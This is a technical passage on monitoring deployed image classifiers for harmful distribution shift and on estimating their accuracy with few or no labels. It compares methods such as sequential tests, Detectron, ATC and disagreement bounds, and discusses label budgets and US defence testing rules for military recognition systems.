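Repeated checking requires special limits. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run once a minute on fresh images, would raise about three false alarms an hour with no shift at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that an ordinary confidence limit also soon exceeds its stated rate of false alarms when it is checked repeatedly on one growing sample. The limits they propose hold at all times simultaneously. If the error rate never exceeds the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the user sets in advance. The guarantee does not depend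 on the type of shift, but it requires independent examples. If people label only some of the images, they must choose them at random, because labeling only suspicious images makes the model look worse than it is.

In one experiment, the researchers distorted handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digits sideways was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks the least troublesome to a person. In another experiment, they added three densities of fog to photographs, and only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

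The alarm may still come late. When conditions can keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance masks a sudden failure. In the example with the 10% line, if the error rate is 5% over 10,000 labelled images and then jumps to 25%, the average will not pass 10% until about 3,300 more labelled images have arrived. The lower limit will pass it even later. Starting a new test with every example would shorten the delay, but would guarantee only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ examples, or 20 if δ is 5%. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 examples between false alarms would require setting δ to 0.01%.

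Labels are usually scarce, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from a second model. The method measures the error rate against the second model's labels, then uses the images with true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. In a test on photographs with increasing noise, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the permitted level at step 600, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, after the model had processed about 2,560 more images. A method that used only the true labels raised an alarm only slightly later, at about step 800, and one without labels raised none in the period. The test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delay.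 In a similar test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in error, so larger losses of accuracy are detected sooner.

### Models trained to disagree

True labels may not arrive during a battle. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a test called Detectron that doesn't need them. It trains new copies of the model to give the same answers as the original on the training data but different answers on a small target sample. The copies can do this easily if the training data don't determine the answers for images like those in the sample, but otherwise they cannot disagree much without also getting training images wrong. The training gives all the target examples together less weight than a single training example, so that agreement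 on the training data takes priority.

Some disagreement is possible even on familiar data, so the developers repeat the procedure on 100 random source samples of the same size. The test raises an alarm if disagreement on the target sample is higher than on 95% of the source samples. The table shows detection rates for a second version of the test, which compares how uncertain the combined answers are.

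| Data | Target examples | Detectron | KS tests on class probabilities | MMD with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected later | 10 | 35% | 7% | 24% |
| | 50 | 92% | 12% | 5% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 16% | 42% |
| | 50 | 100% | 87% | 69% |
| Heart patients' records | 10 | 45% | 13% | 9% |
| | 50 | 100% | 46% | 27% |

The advantage with ten examples is large, but all three shifts reduced accuracy, so the experiment does not show that Detectron raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. The theorem in Ginsberg and colleagues does not show this either. It shows that sufficiently high disagreement implies covariate shift, not that the model has become less accurate, and the original model may be right where the copies disagree. The method also assumes covariate shift, so it does not cover decoys or changes of allegiance. The 5% false-alarm rate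 applies to each test, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated use.

Detectron also requires the training data and enough computing power to train up to five copies of the model for each new sample, which makes it impractical on a small drone. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) remove both requirements. They train the model from the start with a final layer that represents a range of possible parameters. During use, the software draws many versions of this layer, records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model's normal answers, and compares that rate with those recorded on source data before deployment. Their proof that the method detects harmful shifts and resists raising alarms over harmless ones relies on assumptions about the shift and the right answers.

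### A monitor for ship decks

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework from the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center that combines several of these checks. It is designed for software that would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. The software would keep learning while in use, so the framework has to detect both changes on the deck and damage from retraining, because a model that learns new conditions can lose accuracy on old ones.

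An ensemble of classifiers analyses each image, and a manager program chooses the final answer based on each classifier's estimated reliability. The environment model is an autoencoder trained on the initial data. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a high reconstruction error indicates a shift. The design also uses this model to generate likely future images, which the software could use to forecast when the system will stop meeting its requirements. Because the true accuracy on live images is unknown, a separate performance monitor compares the classifiers' confidence and related scores with those requirements. It also reruns a fixed test set to check for forgetting. When the system fails a requirement, the monitor can notify the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

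Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the framework on small images of rotated digits, but not on video from a ship. The rebuilding error rose as the digits turned farther from the angles in the training data. A classifier trained on rotations of 0 to 10 degrees classified every image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees, so an alarm at the edge of the training range would have been premature. Retraining kept accuracy up when the rotation changed slowly but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. In the slow case, the performance monitor raised an alarm for the versions that adapted too little. They left tests of forecasting and certification to later work, along with tests on images more like those from deck cameras.

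The retraining method adds images to the training data when the model is confident of their labels. A model as overconfident as the missile recogniser that General Simpson described would add mostly wrong labels and then be trained on its own mistakes. Tests on digits are unlikely to reveal this risk.

### Responding to an alarm

As with rare targets, most alarms will be false if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose a harmful shift is present on one day in a hundred, and a unit runs a daily test that detects 90% of these shifts and has a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 days, the unit would get about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones. Shutting the model down each time would be wasteful, and users would soon ignore the alarm.

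An easier response is to keep the model running, have people check its output more closely and look for the cause. A batch test cannot distinguish a dirty lens from new terrain, but an operator can inspect the lens and sensor settings in minutes. If the cause remains unclear, analysts can label a random sample of recent images. With 100 labels, a measured accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is narrow enough to rule out the original 98%. Retraining should wait for these labels, in case the cause is concept shift.

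Immediate shutdown makes sense when nobody checks the model's output before it has serious effects, provided that a safe alternative is ready. But if unfamiliar images switch the system off, an opponent might be able to disable it by painting strange patterns on a few roofs, even if the patterns would never have fooled the model.

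## Estimating accuracy without labels

To decide whether to keep using a model after an alarm, users need to know how often it is right. Label-free methods estimate this from the model, labelled source data and unlabelled target data. As the impossibility results imply, every such estimate depends on an assumption about the shift. To compare methods, researchers hide the labels of a target data set, estimate the accuracy, and then check the estimate against the labels. They report the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, called "average error" below. For example, a method that estimates 80% and 60% when the true accuracies are 75% and 70% has an average error of 7.5 points.

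### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target images, which is too high if the model is overconfident. The difference of confidences method reduces this error by taking the accuracy measured on the source images and subtracting the drop in average confidence from source to target.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy in the target domain by counting images instead of averaging their confidence scores. The user picks a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence below it equals the model's source error. The estimated accuracy is the share of target images with confidence above that threshold.

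| | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Source images (eight classified correctly) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Target images | 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.51 |

The source error is 20%, so two source images must fall below the threshold, and 0.7 achieves this. Six target images are above 0.7, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 75%, and the difference of confidences gives 69%. Ten images are far too few in practice, because any threshold between 0.65 and 0.80 fits the source data equally well, and the estimate varies from 40% to 70% with the threshold.

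The two source images below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong. Some wrong answers may lie above it, as long as equally many right answers lie below it. In any data set,

estimate − true accuracy = (share wrong and above the threshold) − (share right and below it)

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that, on the source data, the share of examples above it equals the share the model classifies correctly. It assumes that the two shares remain equal on the target data, which nobody can check without labels.

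Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text data. The table shows average errors after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a constant to make its confidence match its accuracy on source data. "New subtypes" means the target images belong to known classes but to subtypes absent from training. A military equivalent would be testing a model on a type of tank that was not in its training data, after training it on other types.

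| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Animals (Living-17), same subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects (Nonliving-26), same subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
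| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its error was much larger on new subtypes. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem with one reliable feature and one misleading cue, and proved that ATC stays accurate if only the cue's link to the right answer changes. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the target data lack the most clear-cut examples of each class.

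### A recogniser that is confident and wrong

The table applies ATC to an invented recogniser that is as overconfident as the one General Simpson described, with 1,000 images from each domain.

| | Right, above threshold | Wrong, above | Right, below | Wrong, below | ATC estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 860 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Target | 230 | 670 | 20 | 80 | 90% | 25% |

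The estimate is 65 points too high. For ATC to be correct, 750 target images would have to fall below the threshold, so the recogniser's confidence would have to drop as fast as its accuracy. A model's confidence often drops when an image is blurred or noisy, but it may not when an unfamiliar view of a missile resembles another class the model was trained on. Temperature scaling would not solve this, because it uses one constant fitted to source data. With only two classes, it would not move any image across the threshold.

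Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that on benchmarks, too, ATC and similar methods usually overestimate accuracy, and that the gap grows as true accuracy falls. The estimates are therefore least reliable when a model performs badly and the user needs to reject it.

### Disagreement between two training runs

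A developer can train the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds and count how often the two copies disagree on target images. If each copy is wrong on 20% of the images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% (if they make identical mistakes) to 40% (if they have no mistakes in common). Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. On three collections of small images, without a change of domain, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 20% would suggest an error of 20% to 26%.

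They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the whole set of possible copies is calibrated. For example, take all the images that 80% of copies would label "tank" and 20% "truck". Two random copies disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the set is calibrated, 80% of these images show tanks and 20% show trucks. A random copy then mistakes a tank for a truck with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and a truck for a tank with probability 0.2 × 0.8, so its error is also 32%. But if only half of these images show tanks, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 50%, while disagreement is still 32%. (The theorem requires calibration only when the classes are pooled together, which is a slightly weaker condition.)

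*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when a user most needs the estimate, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Confirming the calibration that makes disagreement informative is therefore as hard as confirming the accuracy itself.

The results under distribution shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others, using the same seven classes. With networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the 12 changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Garg and colleagues found that accuracy estimates were off by an average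 of 5.7 points on satellite images, 17.9 on Amazon reviews and 23.5 on animals from new subtypes.

The method also requires training a second copy of the model. A unit or ally that receives only the finished model cannot do this, so the supplier would have to provide both copies.

### Agreement-on-the-line

When developers plot many models' accuracy on source images against their accuracy on target images, the points sometimes lie close to a straight line. Agreement-on-the-line uses this pattern to estimate target accuracy. Developers measure how often pairs of models agree on source images and on target images, which takes no labels, then fit a line to those points and assume that accuracy follows the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source images and 75% of target images, and another on 94% and 83%. Target agreement rises by 2 points for every point of source agreement, so a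 model with 92% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 79%. In practice, researchers use many more pairs and usually rescale the percentages before fitting the line.

The estimate fails if source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy. For example, a line cannot separate retrained copies like those of D'Amour and colleagues, because their source accuracies were nearly the same. In a harder case, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 45 classifiers on tissue slides from a different hospital by the difference of confidences, which starts from each model's source accuracy. The rank correlation with true accuracy was only 0.05.

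The relation can even reverse. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) retells an old, possibly untrue anecdote about a model meant to find tanks in a forest. All the training photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on clear days, so the model learned to recognise brightness. If several models relied on brightness to different degrees, those that relied on it most could have the highest source accuracy and the lowest accuracy on tanks in sunshine. The models might still agree with one another about the sunny photographs, and the line would then predict high accuracy for all of them.

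### Correcting for label shift

If the only change is in how common targets are, a user can work out the new precision from the share of images that the detector flags. Let s be its sensitivity, a its false-alarm rate and π the unknown share of targets. The flagged share q is then

q = sπ + a(1 − π), and so π = (q − a) / (s − a)

Suppose tests in the source domain gave a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and the detector flags 26% of images in the new domain. The share of new images that contain a target is then (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 20%. Correct alarms make up 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of all new images, so precision is 18/26, or about 69%. With more than two classes, the user solves a set of such equations, one for each class.

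The sampling error is manageable for this detector. With 1,000 target images, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, and dividing by 0.8 raises this to 3.4 points for the share of targets. A weak detector is much less useful. If its sensitivity were 0.5 and its false-alarm rate 0.4, the user would divide by 0.1, and a 1-point error in the flagged share would become a 10-point error in the share of targets.

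A wrong assumption does more damage. If unfamiliar farm machinery raises the false-alarm rate to 0.15, the same flagged share of 26% means that only about 15% of the images contain targets and precision is 51%. This change cannot be detected from the flagged share alone, but gross violations can. For example, if the detector flagged 5% of the images, the formula would give a negative share of targets, so the detector's sensitivity or false-alarm rate must have changed.

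### Bounds from a worst-case critic

Rosenfeld and Garg set out to find a floor under a model's accuracy instead of a best guess. For two models h and h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, h′) as their rate of disagreement on target images minus their rate on source images. If h′ always gave the right answer, disagreeing with it would be the same as making an error, so

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, right answers)

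The user does not know the right answers on the target images. The software therefore trains another model, called the critic, to agree with h on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. The critic represents a pessimistic guess at what the right answers could be. The method assumes that the true discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is then at most

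source error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images, and the last term allows for sampling error. Suppose the source error is 2%, and the critic disagrees with h on 1% of source images and 21% of target images. The discrepancy is 20 points. With 10,000 images from each domain and δ set to 1%, the allowance is 3.4 points. The error is at most about 25%, so accuracy is at least about 75%. The allowance is far smaller than in the older error bound.

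The assumption is reasonable unless someone is trying to make the model fail, such as an opponent using decoys. Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is true exactly when the bound holds. Unlabelled images therefore cannot prove that the bound holds.

Their critic is a linear rule that uses either the model's internal features or its raw class scores. Using features gives the critic more ways to disagree with the model, which makes the bound more likely to hold but looser. ODD, Mishra and Liu's method, is designed to tighten the bound. The original critic is trained to agree with the model on source images and disagree on target images, and these goals conflict where the images look alike. ODD trains a separate classifier to tell source from target and gives little weight to disagreement on target images that look like source images. This adds the assumption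 that the model makes no more errors on such images in the target domain than in the source domain.

Mishra and Liu compared both bounds with other estimators on ten collections of images and one of online comments. One of those estimators, confidence optimal transport (COT), estimates error as the amount the model's target outputs would have to change to match the source class frequencies. A bound "held" if it did not overstate accuracy.

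| Method | Average error (points) | Cases in which it held | Average overstatement in the other cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% | 12.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% | 8.6 |
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 28.4 | 100% | none |
| Disagreement discrepancy, raw scores | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| ODD, features | 25.4 | 99% | 3.1 |
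| ODD, raw scores | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

An estimator with no bias would overstate accuracy about half the time, but ATC overstated it in 71% of cases and average confidence in 90%. So a low estimate from these methods is a stronger reason to reject a model than a high estimate is to accept it.

The bounds overstated accuracy much less often but were often too low to be useful. With raw scores, the original bound was about 15 points from the true figure on average. A model that was 85% accurate might get a floor of 70%, too low for a user who needed 80%. ODD's floor was about 3 points closer, but it failed in about one case in 15, although δ was 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect ODD sometimes overestimates how much the two domains overlap.

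Much of the reliability may also have come from the allowance for sampling error. When Mishra and Liu left it out, the raw-score bounds held in only 68% of cases for the original method and 49% for ODD. The allowance shrinks as the number of images grows, so a user with millions of images might get a tighter bound that fails more often.

All these figures exclude models trained to make source and target features look alike. For those models, the raw-score bounds held in only about three-quarters of cases, probably because the training had removed differences that the critic needed.

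### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw class scores because converting them to probabilities discards information. The software places reference points, called anchors, among the scores of labelled source images. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby answer is right, with less effect at greater distances. The software learns each anchor's position, strength and reach from the source data, then averages the estimated chance of a right answer over all target images to estimate accuracy. An image whose scores are far from every anchor gets the chance of a random guess. This is a sensible precaution against confidence in unfamiliar inputs, but it does not help if an unfamiliar object produces scores much like those of a familiar one.

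The table shows average errors for the main version of ALSA on six of its ten image and text tests, and the mean over all ten, which was calculated from the paper's results.

| Target data | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage, 10 classes | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The same, 100 classes | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
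| Amazon reviews, first group | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Digits on changed backgrounds | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects in a new domain | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Mean of all ten tests | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

ATC was better than ALSA on the first three of these tests, but its largest error was more than five times ALSA's. For a user who does not know what kind of shift to expect, ALSA's smaller worst case probably matters more. Liu and colleagues also tested ALSA on a network of research papers that changes over time, where its average error was 1.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the difference of confidences and 25.3 for ATC.

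Deng and colleagues examine both how confident a model is and how its predictions are spread across the classes. After a shift, a model may assign nearly everything to a few classes with high confidence. To detect this, they arrange the class probabilities in a table with one row per image and one column per class, and calculate its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. They divide this by √(min(n, k) × n) for n images and k classes, so that the highest possible score is 1. For example, with four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain that two images belong to each class, and 0.71 if it is certain that all four belong to the same class, although average confidence is 100% in both cases. If the model gives every image even odds, the score is 0.5.

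The user needs a fitted line to convert the score into an estimate of accuracy. Developers can fit this line by damaging labelled source images with blur, noise and other effects, then measuring the score and the accuracy on each damaged set. Across four groups of image tests, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for ATC. It also ranked competing models more reliably. On the tissue slides, its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for ATC.

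A line fitted to artificial damage may not apply to other changes. Garg and colleagues fitted such a line for the difference of confidences on animals of familiar subtypes. It reduced the average error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without a fitted line.

Rare targets are a more serious problem for the nuclear norm. Deng and colleagues found that it became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Military targets are often much rarer than that. If 1% of images contain a target, a perfect detector scores 0.77, close to the 0.71 of a detector that labels everything as background. In Deng and colleagues' tests, average confidence and the difference of confidences remained closely related to accuracy when classes were imbalanced.

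Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model's predictions alongside those of the model being tested. Their method, FRAP, has four steps.

1. The foundation model gives its own class probabilities for each target image.
2. The software rescales them to resemble the probabilities of the model under test as closely as possible.
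3. It blends the two sets of probabilities and gives more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image.
4. It scores how well the tested model's answer matches the blend, and applies a threshold set on source data, as in ATC.

With CLIP as the foundation model, FRAP's average error over 18 image tests was 6.5 points. The best alternative, a version of COT with a threshold, had an error of 6.7, followed by ATC at about 8.5, average confidence at 12.3, and disagreement between two copies at 14.9. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, FRAP's error was 7.3, so its lead is small and depends on the foundation model. On satellite images, ATC was more accurate, with an error of 2.3 points against 3.4 for FRAP with CLIP.

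The foundation model also contributes less than the design suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced its answers with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. The blend also cannot correct a confidently wrong recogniser when the foundation model is unsure, because it then gives the recogniser more weight. A foundation model that has seen few labelled images of missiles could easily be unsure about them.

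Rankings of estimators also vary between papers. On handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues measured an average error of 3.5 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence. Li and colleagues measured 13.8 for ATC and 2.0 for average confidence. The two groups used different networks, and their tests may have differed in other ways. A user cannot safely choose an estimator just because it ranked first in one paper.

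### From benchmarks to military use

Jiang, Rosenfeld, Deng, Li and their colleagues report results only on image benchmarks. Garg and colleagues, and Mishra and Liu, also tested on text, while Liu and colleagues also tested on text and networks of papers. None of these benchmarks is military. An armed force may have tested such estimators privately, but the closest of these benchmarks to military use is FMoW, a collection of satellite images labelled by land and building use. ATC's estimates on FMoW were off by an average of 2 to 3 points, which is encouraging for changes of place and time. FMoW does not test decoys, new weapons or sensors absent from the training data.

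The benchmarks also consist of classification tasks, in which the model gives one answer for each item. A detector that searches a wide scene may miss a vehicle altogether, in which case it produces no box or confidence score for that vehicle. Because ATC would work from the boxes, it could at best estimate what share of them is correct, not how many vehicles the detector missed.

Another limitation, which Piratla points out, is that developers cannot use estimates based on target data to learn a model's weaknesses in advance. A force preparing for a new theatre may have no images from the new sensor until it arrives there. Once images are available, labelling a random sample would often be better than relying on an estimator, because its reliability does not depend on the type of shift. Estimators are more useful for deciding which of many data streams to label first, or for monitoring a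 model between rounds of labelling.

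## Testing with labelled data, and what defence rules require

Labelling a random sample of images from the new domain avoids the assumptions behind label-free estimates, but labels can be slow and expensive to get in war. An analyst may need other intelligence to decide what a blurred shape is, and a tester who wants images of an enemy launcher may have to borrow or build one. Testers therefore need to know how few labels are enough.

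### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a unit requires a detector to be right on at least 90% of images. A detector with an accuracy of exactly 90% would get n independent images right in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 images and 4.7% for 29. If a detector gets 29 out of 29 right, the unit can therefore claim at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, because a worse detector would produce that result less than one time in twenty. For any required success rate p, the number of images is

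n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

The number rises steeply with the requirement, and also if the test allows some failures.

| Required success rate | Images if no failure is allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers must choose a column before they begin. If they see a failure on the twentieth image and start again with 29 new images, they give a poor detector a second chance to pass by luck.

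The shortest test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of getting 29 images right in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time still fails in a quarter of attempts. Testers need about 180 images to give the 95% detector an 80% chance of passing while keeping the same protection against bad detectors.

If the aim is to measure accuracy instead of passing or failing the detector, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

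1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is now the measured accuracy. A detector that is right on 93% of 400 images has a margin of 2.5 points either way, so its true accuracy probably lies between 90.5% and 95.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,500.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent. Suppose the 400 images come from 20 drone passes, with 20 images from each, and the results within a pass have a correlation of 0.5. The images then carry only as much information as about 38 independent ones (400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)), and the margin grows to about 8 points. Flying more passes would reduce the margin much more than labelling more frames from the same passes.

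Testers must label even more images when targets are rare. To show that the detector's sensitivity is at least 90%, they need it to find 29 out of 29 real targets. If 1% of images contain a target, they would have to label about 2,900 random images to get 29 targets. They could search for targets with the detector itself, but this would leave out the ones it misses, which must be counted to measure sensitivity.

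### When every condition must pass

A detector can have high average accuracy and still fail completely in one condition. If 36 conditions are equally common, and the detector is right 95% of the time in 35 of them and never in the other, its overall accuracy is still 92%. A unit that might have to fight in any of these conditions may require the detector to pass in each one separately.

Three types of landscape, three times of day, two seasons and two sensors make 36 combinations. At 29 images each, the test takes 1,044 images, and the unit approves the detector only if it makes no mistakes. This rule limits the risk of approving a detector that falls short in at least one condition to 5%, but a detector that is right 99% of the time in every condition would pass only about once in 36,000 attempts. Allowing up to four failures in each condition raises that detector's chance of passing to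 93%, but requires 89 images per condition, or 3,204 in total, more than a hundred times the original 29.

A unit might instead use the detector only in the conditions where it passes. The 5% risk then applies to each condition separately. If the detector's accuracy were just below 90% in all 36 conditions, it would still pass the 29-image test in one or two of them by luck. To keep the risk of wrongly passing any condition below 5%, each condition needs 63 correct answers in a row, or 2,268 images altogether.

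Testers can reduce the number of conditions by choosing combinations that together cover every pair of values. In this example, nine combinations are enough, requiring 261 images at 29 each, but the other 27 combinations go untested. Because failures may lie anywhere in the operating envelope, the Department of Defense recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance. The tests it recommends for this search for failures by using each result to choose the next input. This finds faults efficiently but cannot estimate the error rate.

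### Getting more from each label

Stratified sampling divides the unlabelled images into groups, takes a random sample from each and weights each group's result by the group's size. It needs fewer labels than simple random sampling when the groups differ in accuracy. Suppose the detector is highly confident about 90% of the images and is right on 99% of those, but on only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 93%. A simple random sample of 400 images gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. A stratified sample gives the same margin with about 205 labels if it has the same mix of groups as the collection, or about 120 if testers oversample the less confident group, taking 42 images from it and 78 from the confident group.

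The formula makes the smallest of these tests look more reliable than it is. If the group's error rate were 1%, testers would often find no mistakes in 78 images, but that result could also occur with a true error rate of nearly 4%. More importantly, if the detector is confident and wrong, as the missile recogniser was, labelling a random sample from the confident group will reveal it. The detector's confidence affects only how many labels this method saves, whereas it determines the result of a label-free estimate. Dividing the images into groups poorly can make the estimate less precise than simple random sampling would, but it does not bias the estimate.

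Conditioned sampling extends the idea to the model's internal features. Software searches for a small set of images whose features match the distribution in the whole collection more closely than a random set's would. This helps when the features reflect what makes an image difficult. But a decoy and a real launcher may have almost the same features, and then matching the distribution does little to help estimate how often the model confuses them.

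In active testing, software predicts which images the model is likely to get wrong and selects those more often. An image with five times the usual chance of selection counts one-fifth as much, which removes the bias from uneven selection. However, a single mistake on an image predicted to be easy can distort the result. If that image had a tenth of the usual chance of selection, the mistake counts ten times, and in a sample of 100 it raises the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points. Testers can limit this effect by giving every image a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

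The method that Zhang and colleagues used for monitoring, which combines a few true labels with many from a second model, also suits a single test:

error = (error rate on all images, judged by the second model) + (average correction on the truly labelled images)

Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on 10,000 images. On a random subset with true labels, its labels wrongly indicate an error in 2% of cases and miss a real one in 1%. Subtracting the difference of 1 percentage point gives an estimate of 7%. About 190 true labels then give the same margin of error as 400 would without the second model. If the second model were wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3%, the corrections would vary so much that the plain labelled sample would do better, unless testers gave the second model less weight. Savings can be smaller in practice; in the monitoring experiment, the method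 shortened the delay before the alarm by only about a fifth compared with true labels alone.

Testers can also reduce the number of labels they need after retraining by running the old and new versions on the same images. Suppose the new version corrects 12 mistakes among 400 images and introduces 4, raising accuracy by 2 points. The images that both versions get right or both get wrong cancel out, and the margin of error on the improvement is about 2 points. With a separate sample of 400 for each version, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and matching the paired comparison would take nearly three times as many labels. Even so, if the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

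### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation produces labels with almost no extra work, because the software already has the position of each tank it draws. The Department of Defense recommends simulation for situations too dangerous for live tests, for large numbers of enemy weapons acting together, and for searching thousands of scenarios for rare failures. Live tests should then check whether the real system behaves as the simulated one did, especially in extreme cases.

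Testers can use simulated failures to decide where to look for problems, but success in simulation is weaker evidence that a model works. Ten thousand simulated trials can reduce the sampling error to half a percentage point, but they measure the detector's accuracy only in the simulator. Learned models can respond to details that people ignore, such as sensor noise or slight delays between inputs, and the simulator's programmers may have left these out. The guidebook also cautions that a simulation approved for testing conventional systems will probably need to be validated again before testers use it for a learned model.

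Live trials can correct a simulation, just as true labels can correct a second model. If a simulator predicts 90% success but matched live trials show that it overestimates success by 6 points, 84% is the better estimate. But this correction applies to the conditions in which the live trials took place. The Department of Defense states that methods for extending a small set of live data cannot validate a simulation where there is no live data and behaviour may change abruptly. An air force that has live trials from the desert but only simulations of snow therefore still lacks evidence about performance in real snow.

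### US rules for a moved or retrained model

Defence ministries divide test and evaluation into two kinds, developmental and operational. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe both in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational tests measure whether ordinary troops can accomplish a mission with it in conditions close to combat. An aircraft traditionally passes developmental tests before it begins operational ones. The study's committee concluded that this sequence fails for learned models, which need retraining as conditions change and then testing under both the old and new conditions. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this at the time.

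Two of the main US documents are binding. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the central one for weapons, and Instruction 5000.61 covers the validation of models and simulations. The guidebook is advisory, as are the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) test frameworks it summarises.

| Document | Status | What applies when a model moves or changes |
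|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding, for weapon systems | Testing of any change made after the initial operational tests; new senior approval for some autonomous weapons |
| Instruction 5000.61 | Binding | Verification and validation throughout a model's life; official acceptance for a specific intended use |
| Guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems | Advisory | Possible repetition of validation, system tests and certification under the directive |
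| CDAO framework for operational tests | Advisory | Continuous measurement, with performance thresholds that trigger action |

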